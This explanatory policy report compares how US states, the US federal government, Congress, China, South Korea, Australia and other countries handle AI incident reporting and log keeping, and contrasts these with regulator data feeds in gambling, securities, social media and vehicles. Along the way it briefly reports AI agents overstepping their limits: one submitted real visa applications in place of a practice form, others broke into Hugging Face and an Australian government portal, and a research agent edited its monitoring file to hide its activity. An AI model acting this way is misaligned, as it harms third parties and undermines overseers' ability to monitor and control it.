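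Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits are annual, and LegiScan's summary mentions rules on the auditor's access and on retaining and publishing the results. The summary doesn't list logs among the things the auditor must be able to access, but an auditor would have good reason to read them to check whether a developer followed its own safety framework. Before the governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, MS Law Group expected most of the law's operational requirements to start by 2028, a year after it formally takes effect.

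The public will see little of this material. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, but its Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from 2027. Illinois plans its first such report for 2028. State officials can still share individual reports. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as possible recipients in California.

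SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer could then meet its state duty by following the federal standard. So far, there are few federal standards the office could designate.

### The federal position

No federal law imposes a general duty on frontier developers to disclose AI incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on the training and safety testing of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

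In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before their release. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The analysis still calls the result a licensing system in practice, partly because the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would share the details only with selected companies. Early access lets officials test what a model can do, but it gives them no record of what the model does after release or has already done inside the company.

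The administration took up incident reporting in October, after one of Anthropic's models submitted visa applications to the State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and the rest in August, and the department processed none of them.

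Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. The next day, the leaders of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in a statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the statement in full and noted that it didn't explain how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties would apply.

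Unlike SB 53, a statement to the press cannot by itself create a legal duty. This one did not define "incident", set a deadline in hours or days, or specify a form or office for the report. The task force did not fill those gaps with new rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, where participants discussed no new laws or regulations, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Developers still have some reason to comply, since an administration that has already used export controls against a developer can create difficulties for any that ignores the demand. But at the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) still wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report.

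The visa case would probably not have been a critical safety incident in any of the three states, because nobody was hurt, no one stole any weights, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the model deceived Anthropic. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials similarly found that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below their threshold. If a 72-hour limit had applied to the visa applications, Anthropic's notice would have been at least five days late.

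The federal government may set up a more regular reporting channel. The White House's AI task force put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and other problems. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027.

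Companies may hesitate to use such a system if a report could become evidence against them. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Emergent is a software vendor, and its account is weaker evidence than a published order would be. Even if agencies follow the advice, companies might still face private lawsuits or action by a state attorney general.

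### Voluntary practices and the auditor deadline

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the most detailed federal text on incidents, appeared the day after the task force's meeting. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. One is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and another is to notify the government.

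The document uses the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for advanced AI. The term covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The definition does not require an injury. The visa applications and the research agent's edit to its monitoring file would fit this definition much more easily than California's.

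Under the practices, companies should also validate and secure their monitors, since the evidence is of little use if an agent can change it. A developer that followed all ten practices would retain logs and routinely tell the government about problems. Ignoring them would not break any law, although a court or regulator might later ask why the developer had disregarded published federal advice.

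The task force has also obtained dated promises from SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The six companies signed an accord with the White House in September that set no deadlines, and the White House published deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has agreed to do by 31 December 2026: hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

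The pledges are voluntary, and they set a deadline for hiring the auditor, but nothing sets one for finishing the audit. None of the listed commitments includes sending logs or incident reports to the government. An auditor could still improve the evidence available later, for example by finding in January that a company deletes its agents' logs too soon. Whether any authority would learn of that finding depends on terms that the companies and their auditors have not yet made public.

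### Proposals in Congress

Congress has several proposals that would replace parts of this arrangement with binding law. It has enacted none of them.

The first bill in the current group is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed it from the provisions on frontier models in the Great American AI Act, a long discussion draft from June 2026. They introduced it with four colleagues from both parties on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

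The June draft defined incidents differently from the states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft's definition of a "critical safety incident" did not require actual harm, but also left out deception by a model. A theft of weights that injured nobody could therefore have been reportable under the draft but not in California. The case of the research agent that hid its activity from its monitors could have been reportable in California but not under the draft. The draft also covered developers with as little as $50 million in revenue, whereas the states apply no revenue test to their basic duty to report incidents.

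Many critics worried about the effect on state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The July bill was narrower. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supported it, said it would override new state laws on incident reporting, outside audits and risk disclosures. Illinois had signed SB 315 seventeen days before the bill was introduced, so a cut-off date could have decided whether the law's 72-hour rule survived.

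Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. It now competes with two other proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three and finds that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would allow the government to block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so if one passed, developers might have to satisfy federal rules as well as the three sets of state deadlines.

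The bills differ mainly in who examines the models and what requirements developers would have to meet. The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

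The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) and released the draft about two weeks later. Maloy is its only Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but think its biggest problem is its timetable, because most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, evaluators might not arrive until the middle of 2028. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders, however, would begin almost immediately.

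The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability could affect logging even without a rule about it. A developer might need logs to show what its model did and why, but the person suing would want the same records, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to create fewer of them. A minimum retention rule would prevent the company from doing so.

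Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web described the reaction that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

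Some supporters of federal action want a more modest measure. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that Congress could plausibly create an incident-reporting regime, and that recent failures in AI testing came from faulty test environments, which long-established cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If that diagnosis is right, a useful report would describe how the test environment was connected to the internet and which safeguards failed, as well as what the model did.

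### Where the logs would go

The proposals differ most from the state laws in letting outsiders examine models. An evaluator with access to a model can give it new tasks and observe its behaviour, but needs the company's records to learn what it did earlier, such as whether an agent tried to copy weights on a particular day. Hashim and colleagues' comparison covers testing, approval and liability, and mentions no duty to keep or transmit behaviour logs.

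The table therefore marks the position on logs as unclear for the proposals.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main reporting or inspection rule | Must raw logs be kept, shown or sent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | Incident report within 15 days; risk summaries every three months | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Incident report within 72 hours | Not sent: the report is a short statement |
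| SB 315, Illinois | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Incident report within 72 hours; regular risk summaries; annual outside audit | Not sent as a routine; auditors may need to see them |
| June 2026 executive order | In force, but the framework is voluntary | Government access to models before release | No legal duty |
| Federal key practices | Voluntary guidance | Notify the government of incidents | Companies should retain evidence; no legal duty |
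| White House pledges | Voluntary | External auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | No legal duty |
| FRONTIER Act, original | Not enacted | Federal framework that would override new state incident-reporting laws | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Not enacted | Evaluation by independent organisations | Unclear |
| MONITOR Act | Not enacted | Evaluation by independent organisations; approval before release | Unclear |
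| SAFE AI Act | Not enacted; discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Unclear; evaluators could read logs on site if given the right |
| Anthropic's draft | Not enacted; under revision | Evaluation by unlicensed evaluators; court order needed to block a model | Unclear |

The SAFE AI Act could give an authority the most direct access to logs, since an official working inside a company could read them there without the company sending copies anywhere. For that to happen, the Act would have to cover records of past behaviour as well as access to the model, and require companies to keep those records long enough for the official to request them. On-site staff might not learn more than they would from a data feed.

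## What do China and other countries require?

Unlike California, China sets a minimum period for keeping logs. Since 2017, companies that run computer networks there have had to keep network logs for at least six months. AI providers must also report certain content and users to the authorities without being asked. Most of these rules exist to protect networks and control online content, so they often don't cover cases in which the AI system itself misbehaves. South Korea's general AI law relies on risk management and inspections. Australia plans to make developers report incidents, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website.

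### China's six-month rule

The rule on network logs is in the Cybersecurity Law. The Library of Congress's *China* (2026) explains that amendments in force since 1 January 2026 raised the law's fines, extended its reach abroad and added state support for AI. The new Article 20 also calls for stronger risk monitoring and security supervision of AI, but it places no duty on companies.

Article 23 of the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* requires network operators to record how their networks are running and any security incidents, and to keep the "relevant network logs" for at least six months (2026 translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). Network operators include companies that offer a chatbot or an agent online.

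The EU AI Act also has a six-month minimum, but for a different kind of record. A network log may contain little more than connection times, internet addresses and errors. If the lamp shop's delivery agent ran in China, its provider could probably comply with Article 23 by recording that the agent connected to the customer database at 09:00:46, without keeping the manager's instruction or the agent's reasoning.

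Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* explains that under the original law, an authority that found a company wasn't keeping its logs would first warn it and order it to fix the problem. The amended law lets the authority fine the company immediately. The maximum fine for breaches with especially serious consequences is now 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million.

### Reports about content and users

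Two sets of rules deal more directly with what an AI system receives and produces. The deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, cover software that generates text, images, audio or video. Article 10 requires providers to review users' inputs and the system's outputs, by machine or by hand, and to keep the related network logs. A provider that finds illegal or harmful material must save a record and report to the authorities.

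The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services followed in August 2023. Legal scholars Zou and Zhang describe them as aimed at services open to the public, and particularly at the safety of the content those services produce. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a user is doing something illegal with the service, the provider must warn the user or restrict the service, keep the relevant records and report the activity.

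Other laws define what is illegal, and their definitions are broad. Article 13 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids using networks to incite separatism or to spread false information that disrupts the economic or social order. A request for a separatist leaflet or for help with fraud could lead to a report. The delivery agent's search of the customer database probably wouldn't, because the agent produced no illegal content and its user did nothing wrong. The measures also exclude AI that a company uses only internally, such as the research agent in the American example.

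Article 14 requires a report but doesn't specify whether the provider must attach the conversation. Authorities can get more through an inspection under Article 19, which requires the provider to explain its training data and algorithms on request and to give inspectors the "necessary" technical and data support.

### How much user content can Chinese authorities see?

The texts set few precise limits. Article 11 of the generative AI measures forbids providers from unlawfully sharing users' inputs and usage records, but a disclosure required by another law would be lawful. Officials conducting inspections must keep personal information and trade secrets confidential.

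Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law is broader, requiring network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to police and national security agencies that are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes. It doesn't list the data these agencies can request, and it doesn't exclude the content of conversations. Any tighter limit would have to come from other laws, such as criminal procedure law.

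Under Article 32, cyberspace authorities and other departments can use information they obtain through their cybersecurity work only for cybersecurity. It is less clear that this restriction covers information the police obtain in a criminal investigation under Article 30.

Leaving names out of a log may not protect users much. Article 26 requires services such as instant messaging and online publishing to collect each user's true identity. If a chatbot is part of such a service, the authorities can use an account number in a log to identify the user.

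### Labels and incident deadlines

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's data. A user can ask for a version without the visible label. If the provider agrees, Article 9 requires it to make the user responsible for labelling, log who received the content, and keep that log for at least six months. The log could help investigators trace a fake video to a customer, but it doesn't have to record how the system made the video.

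A separate set of measures tells companies how quickly to report security incidents. Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to report them "in accordance with regulations". Those regulations took effect on 1 November 2025 and cover both ordinary network operators and operators of critical infrastructure, according to ThreatCluster's *China Implements New Cybersecurity Regulations in 2026*. The deadlines are short:

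- one hour for operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power or telecommunications networks;
- two hours for central government bodies;
- four hours for other network operators, which report to the cyberspace office of their province.

The deadlines apply only to incidents that the regulations class as "relatively major" or worse. An incident reaches that level if, for example, it leaks the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan. The lamp shop's case, which involved 212 customer records, falls far below the threshold. If an agent leaked the personal information of more than a million people, its provider would have four hours to report it, whereas the shortest limit in the EU AI Act is two days.

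The regulations allow a short first report on what happened and how serious it is, with the cause to follow, because few companies could read through an agent's logs in four hours. The company must send a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident. The account should include the suspected cause and any clues for tracing an attacker. These clues will often come from logs, but the company doesn't have to send the logs themselves.

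Companies must also report some problems before they cause harm. Under Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law, a provider that discovers a security defect in its product must fix it, tell users and report it to the authorities. A flaw that let an agent read a login from a settings file could qualify even if no agent had exploited the flaw.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It sets special duties for "high-impact" AI, a category that includes recruitment and loan screening and is similar to the EU's high-risk category. Under Article 34, companies that provide such systems must manage risks, arrange human oversight, and keep documents showing what they did to make the systems safe and reliable. The article doesn't require an automatic record of each decision.

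Article 32 applies to the largest models, which the implementing decree identifies partly by a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in California. Their developers must assess and reduce risks, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry receives information even when nothing has gone wrong, much as California does through its risk summaries. The article doesn't set a deadline for reporting individual incidents.

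If the ministry suspects a breach or receives a complaint, Article 40 lets it demand materials and send officials to inspect the company's premises. If the faulty recruitment update in the earlier example had affected applicants in Seoul, the ministry could have asked for the scores. But the Act would not have required the provider to report the problem to the ministry, and the provider might not have kept the scores.

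The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and it applies to only a few breaches, such as ignoring an order to correct a violation. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### Australia's planned standards

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a public website with data on Australia's health insurance scheme, and took information. OpenAI told the government in September. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that the company emailed a generic public inbox. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI has apologised for the breach and its slow response, and that it is unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law.

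The government was already working on national AI standards, mostly about the electricity and water that data centres use. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) asked for comments on them in September in *Getting it right* (2026). cmwlsn, a journalist who followed the plans, was pleasantly surprised that they also included safety rules for frontier models (*AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, 2026).

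Those rules would have applied to companies that train advanced models in Australia. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reports that such companies would have to disclose "reportable AI incidents" to the federal government. A company that trained its models in another country would have had no such duty, even if its agent broke into an Australian government website.

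The government announced a wider plan on 10 November. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said a new AI safety regulator would enforce standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, wherever it trains its models. Besides reporting incidents, companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks and allow independent assessments of their models.

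Accounts differ on which incidents they would report. According to So, they would have to inform the government of cybersecurity incidents. ABC News also mentions "misaligned behavior", meaning an AI system acting against its developer's intentions, which is a much broader requirement. If a research agent edited its own monitoring file inside the developer's network, the developer might not consider this a cybersecurity incident, but it would clearly be misaligned behaviour.

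So also describes the regulator as already established and the reporting as required, which is an overstatement. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that they create no reporting rule and set no start date. Recommendation 3 is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government has not specified the penalties either. The governing Australian Labor Party expected to legislate the standards early in 2027, according to its *AI in Australia's interests*.

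PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* gives the reasons for a reporting duty. Developers know the most about how their models behave, so the government depends on them for prompt and detailed information. The review found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures suited malicious hacking and were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident. As a result, officials did not consider the wider implications early enough.

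A legal deadline would solve only part of this problem. If the deadline ran from the day a company discovered an incident, it would have led to an earlier Medicare report only if OpenAI knew about the breach well before September. A company that rarely checks its agents' logs could take months to discover a breach and still report on time. None of the six standards that So lists mentions keeping logs or showing them to the regulator, although an independent assessor might ask for them.

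The review also recommended closer contact with developers, including secondments and technical placements at AI companies. Officials who had worked at a developer would know better which records to ask for after an incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government has also agreed to consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". A company facing such a charge would want logs showing that it had taken precautions.

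Australia may find it hard to enforce these duties against companies whose staff and computers are overseas. The review recommended encouraging developers to set up research and training in Australia to give the government more leverage. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, also wants more companies to train models there. She told the Australian Financial Review that the regulator would be effective only if Australia became part of the frontier AI supply chain.

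### Britain and Canada

Since June 2025, medical device manufacturers in Britain have had to report serious incidents to the medicines and devices regulator within two days for a serious public health threat, ten days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and fifteen days for other serious incidents. The rules cover software that qualifies as a medical device, with or without AI, so a faulty diagnostic model could trigger a report.

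Canada came close to adopting a general reporting duty. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, would have required the company responsible for a high-impact system to notify a minister "as soon as feasible" if the system caused material harm or was likely to. It would also have let the minister order the company to hand over certain records. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

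### The four duties compared

The table leaves out Canada's lapsed bill and Britain's rules for medical devices.

| Rules | Keep logs | Produce on request | Report without a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law and incident regulations, China | Network logs, six months | Assistance to police and security agencies | Security defects; larger incidents within one to four hours |
| Deep synthesis and generative AI rules, China | Network logs; records of illegal content and use | Data and technical support during inspections | Illegal content and illegal use |
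| Labelling measures, China | Who received content without a visible label, six months | No separate duty | No separate duty |
| AI Basic Act, South Korea | Documents on safety measures | Materials for an investigation | Results of risk management for the largest models |
| Planned standards, Australia | Not announced | Not announced, apart from independent assessments | Cybersecurity incidents and probably misaligned behaviour; no deadline yet |

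Neither these rules nor the European and American laws already described require a continuous feed of general behaviour logs. But China's ministries and local governments also issue many detailed rules and technical standards, so a feed for a particular industry could exist without appearing in the national AI rules. Electric vehicles in China, for example, already send operating data to government platforms.

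The most common duty is to report certain events, but the events differ so much that a company could have to report an incident in one place but not another. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it would probably not have been a critical safety incident in California. In China, the four-hour limit would have applied to a similar breach only if it had caused much more damage, and South Korea's Act would not have required any report. Australia's planned standards would cover the Medicare breach, because the government is writing them with it in mind.

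## How have machine-to-regulator data feeds worked in other industries?

AI companies don't have to send regulators a continuous feed of logs, but some other industries have supplied data automatically for more than a decade. Dutch gambling companies, American stockbrokers, social media platforms and Chinese carmakers all provide records during normal operations. American car companies report only crashes involving driving software, so their system is the existing one most similar to AI incident reporting.

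### Gambling vaults in the Netherlands

SBC News' *KSA* (2025) explains that the Dutch Remote Gambling Act requires every licence holder, including online casinos, to record its game data in near real time and store it in a separate control database. The gambling regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, and other authorities can retrieve data directly from this database.

Kansspelautoriteit's *Praktische Toelichting Controledatabank (CDB)*, a practical guide for operators, covers how to record betting slips, bonuses, free spins, poker tournaments and a bingo game with several players. Without a rule for each, two casinos might record the same bingo game differently. The regulator also publishes schemas, machine-readable definitions of what each file must contain. If a schema and the written description differ, the schema takes precedence, according to Kansspelautoriteit's *Data model for the CDB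 version 1.1* (2023).

Operators had time to prepare, as the first version of Kansspelautoriteit's *Specifications for the CDB version 1.1* (2023) came out in November 2020, more than ten months before the legal market opened. The tax authority uses part of the same vault and expects operators to run sample files through an online checking service before they launch. The service checks technical matters such as the character set and syntax (Dutch Tax Authority, 2024), so a file can pass and still contain the wrong amounts.

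In April 2023 the regulator also stopped fetching a folder named after the Dutch anti-money-laundering law, and it has banned one method of correcting earlier records.

The vaults let the regulator follow all licensed online gambling without asking each company for files, but data quality remains a problem. SBC News reported in December 2025, four years after the market opened, that the regulator was getting stricter about it. To renew their five-year licences, operators must now pass a new vault integration test, according to IGA Group (2025). This gives the regulator leverage, because a casino can't operate legally without a licence. It has no such leverage over illegal sites, which don't keep vaults and which IGA Group says are a growing part of the market. Each licensed operator pays for its own vault, so the system has no single budget.

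France has had a similar system since it opened its online gambling market in 2010. A sensor between the player and the gambling site copies their exchanges into a vault in France, so the archive holds the actual traffic, not just the operator's later description of it.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the market, needed months to work out what had happened, because each exchange had its own records. In 2012 it ordered the exchanges to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

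The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database that tracks every order for American shares and options from when a broker receives it until it is filled or cancelled. A company jointly owned by the exchanges runs it. Exchanges and brokers synchronise their clocks and record each step in fixed fields, such as time, security, price and quantity. Brokers send their records by the next morning, so the SEC can reconstruct a crash a day later but can't monitor it in real time.

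The US Consolidated Audit Trail has become much larger and more expensive than planned. It was expected to take in 58 billion records a day under the 2016 plan, and now takes in several hundred billion. The exchanges had estimated that running the central database would cost at most about $55 million a year. By 2025 the annual cost had reached $250 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025).

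The SEC has used the data to explain unusual trading. When small investors drove up the price of GameStop shares in January 2021, SEC staff found that the number of accounts trading the stock on a single day had risen from fewer than 10,000 to nearly 900,000 within the month. Before the database existed, they would have had to collect that figure from the brokers.

The SEC has also removed most of the personal data it first intended to collect. In 2020 it dropped social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it told brokers that they no longer had to report the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers. Each customer still has a code, which lets investigators see when the same person places orders through two brokers. To learn who that person is, they have to ask a broker. This is pseudonymisation on a very large scale, and it was fairly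 simple because names and addresses had their own fields.

Most of the litigation has been about money. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, a trade group, challenged the SEC's 2023 plan for sharing the database's cost. A federal appeals court struck down the plan on 25 July 2025 but left the database intact (Sidley, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025). The court found that the SEC had not properly justified letting exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers. Opponents also argue that collecting every investor's orders is unconstitutional, but the court did not decide the case on that ground.

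The SEC responded by cutting costs and changing who pays. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) reported a package of savings that September. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes an interim arrangement in which the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the cost for every trade. Corso's *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending* (2026) reports that Citadel also wanted the SEC to stop the database's operators from spending money collected under the old plan, but the SEC declined to act immediately.

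Citadel and the trade group then challenged another SEC order in the same appeals court. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported them in May 2026 with the *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (Berry and Coleman, 2026).

Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the database from 29 exchanges and associations, with Congress funding it from the federal budget. Exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data, but directly to the SEC. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, so as of December 2026 the exchanges still run the database. The proposal would end the dispute over how to divide the bill among companies, but the database would depend on what Congress was willing to spend each year.

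### The EU's database of moderation decisions

When a social media platform removes a post or suspends an account, EU law requires it to tell the user why. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, calls this explanation a statement of reasons. Platforms must send a copy, without personal data, to a European Commission database. The largest platforms began submitting statements on 25 September 2023, and anyone can search and download them.

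The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed about 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, or roughly 21 million a day. Platforms' software submits them almost in real time. Van de Kerkhof, Goanta and colleagues (2024) call the arrangement "automated transparency".

A statement consists mainly of fixed fields that record what the platform did, whether it relied on the law or on its own terms, what type of content was involved, and whether software detected the content or made the decision. Platforms can add explanations in their own words. The database doesn't include the post itself, so a researcher can learn that a platform removed a video as hate speech but can't check whether the video was hateful.

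The first large audit found serious problems with the data. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compared 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. A "remarkable fraction" of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. For example, X reported in its statements that people did all its moderation, but its transparency report also described automated moderation. According to the audit, the database's format contributed to the problems because it did not fully suit what platforms needed to report. A platform whose rules don't match the database's categories has to choose the nearest one, and two platforms may choose differently.

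*From Reports to Reality* (2025) extends this kind of cross-checking by comparing Instagram's statements with its transparency reports, risk assessment and independent audits. The method can expose contradictions, but documents from the same company can agree and all be wrong. The independent audits that the DSA requires also cover the database, and Zornetta (2026) reviews their findings.

The Commission runs its own consistency checks and warns in its *General FAQ* that some of these may change what the database contains. Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common template for their transparency reports, which should make the reports easier to compare with the database.

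The database lets people outside the companies see how they moderate content. *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, used it, with ordinary data-analysis software, to study how the law affects moderation. But the audits found errors in the fields where companies describe their own conduct. The Commission pays for the database, and each platform pays to connect to it.

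### Electric vehicles in China

While an electric car in China is being driven, it sends data to its manufacturer, including its position, speed, battery condition and faults. The manufacturer passes the data on to a public platform.

The system began as a platform for electric buses at the Beijing Olympics, then grew into a citywide platform and later a national one, according to slides published by Development Asia (2023). By November 2023 the national platform had connected more than 16 million vehicles. Shanghai also had its own monitoring centre, run by a private non-profit organisation. In 2015 the centre was tracking more than 20,000 cars, shown as green and grey dots on a large screen, according to Shanghai Today's *Research center monitors green cars* (2015).

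China's national platform receives electric car data from manufacturers, not directly from the cars. Quartz's *How China's electric car surveillance system works* describes a proposal to connect cars directly, which was never carried out. Manufacturers therefore hold a copy of all the data and could in principle filter or delay what they pass on. The article also suggests that government access to the data could hurt Chinese carmakers' sales abroad.

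A Chinese national standard sets the format for data feeds from electric vehicles. The latest edition, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical specifications for remote service and management system for electric vehicles* (2025), took effect on 1 December 2025. It divides the system into a terminal in the car, the company's platform and the public platform.

*GB/T 32960.4-2025* (2025) requires a car that has been offline to send the missing data as soon as it reconnects. Readings can normally be up to 30 seconds apart, but around a serious fault they can be no more than one second apart, starting 30 seconds before the alarm. Since a car can't predict when a fault will occur, it has to record at the faster rate all the time and then discard most of the detail. An AI provider could similarly keep full logs for a short time and send them only when an alert occurs.

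Authorities use the data to supervise vehicle safety and administer subsidies. The benefit for subsidies is easy to see, because officials can check whether a bus that earned its maker a subsidy has been driven, but it is much harder to show how many battery fires the platform has prevented. Carmakers pay for the terminals and their own platforms, and government bodies support the public platforms.

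### Crash reports from automated vehicles

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes involving driving software. The list included carmakers, robotics firms and software companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA already had the power to order companies to file reports, so it did not need a new law.

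The order covers automated driving systems, such as a robotaxi's, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers "Level 2" driver-assistance systems, which steer and control the speed but require the driver to pay attention throughout. A crash is reportable only if one of these systems was on during the crash or at some point in the 30 seconds before it.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The original required companies to report the most serious crashes within 24 hours. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect that June, gives companies five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or hits a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle has to be towed away. Companies report many of the less serious crashes involving these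 systems once a month.

The five days begin when the company receives notice of the crash, which can come from the car, a customer, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report even if it hasn't confirmed the information. NHTSA designed the order this way to get reports while the evidence was fresh, though this means some early reports are incomplete or wrong. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can lead to penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

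This is by far the cheapest of the systems with a cost figure. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA expects to receive 9,574 reports and updates a year. At two hours of staff time each, these will cost companies about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $250 each. This excludes NHTSA's own costs.

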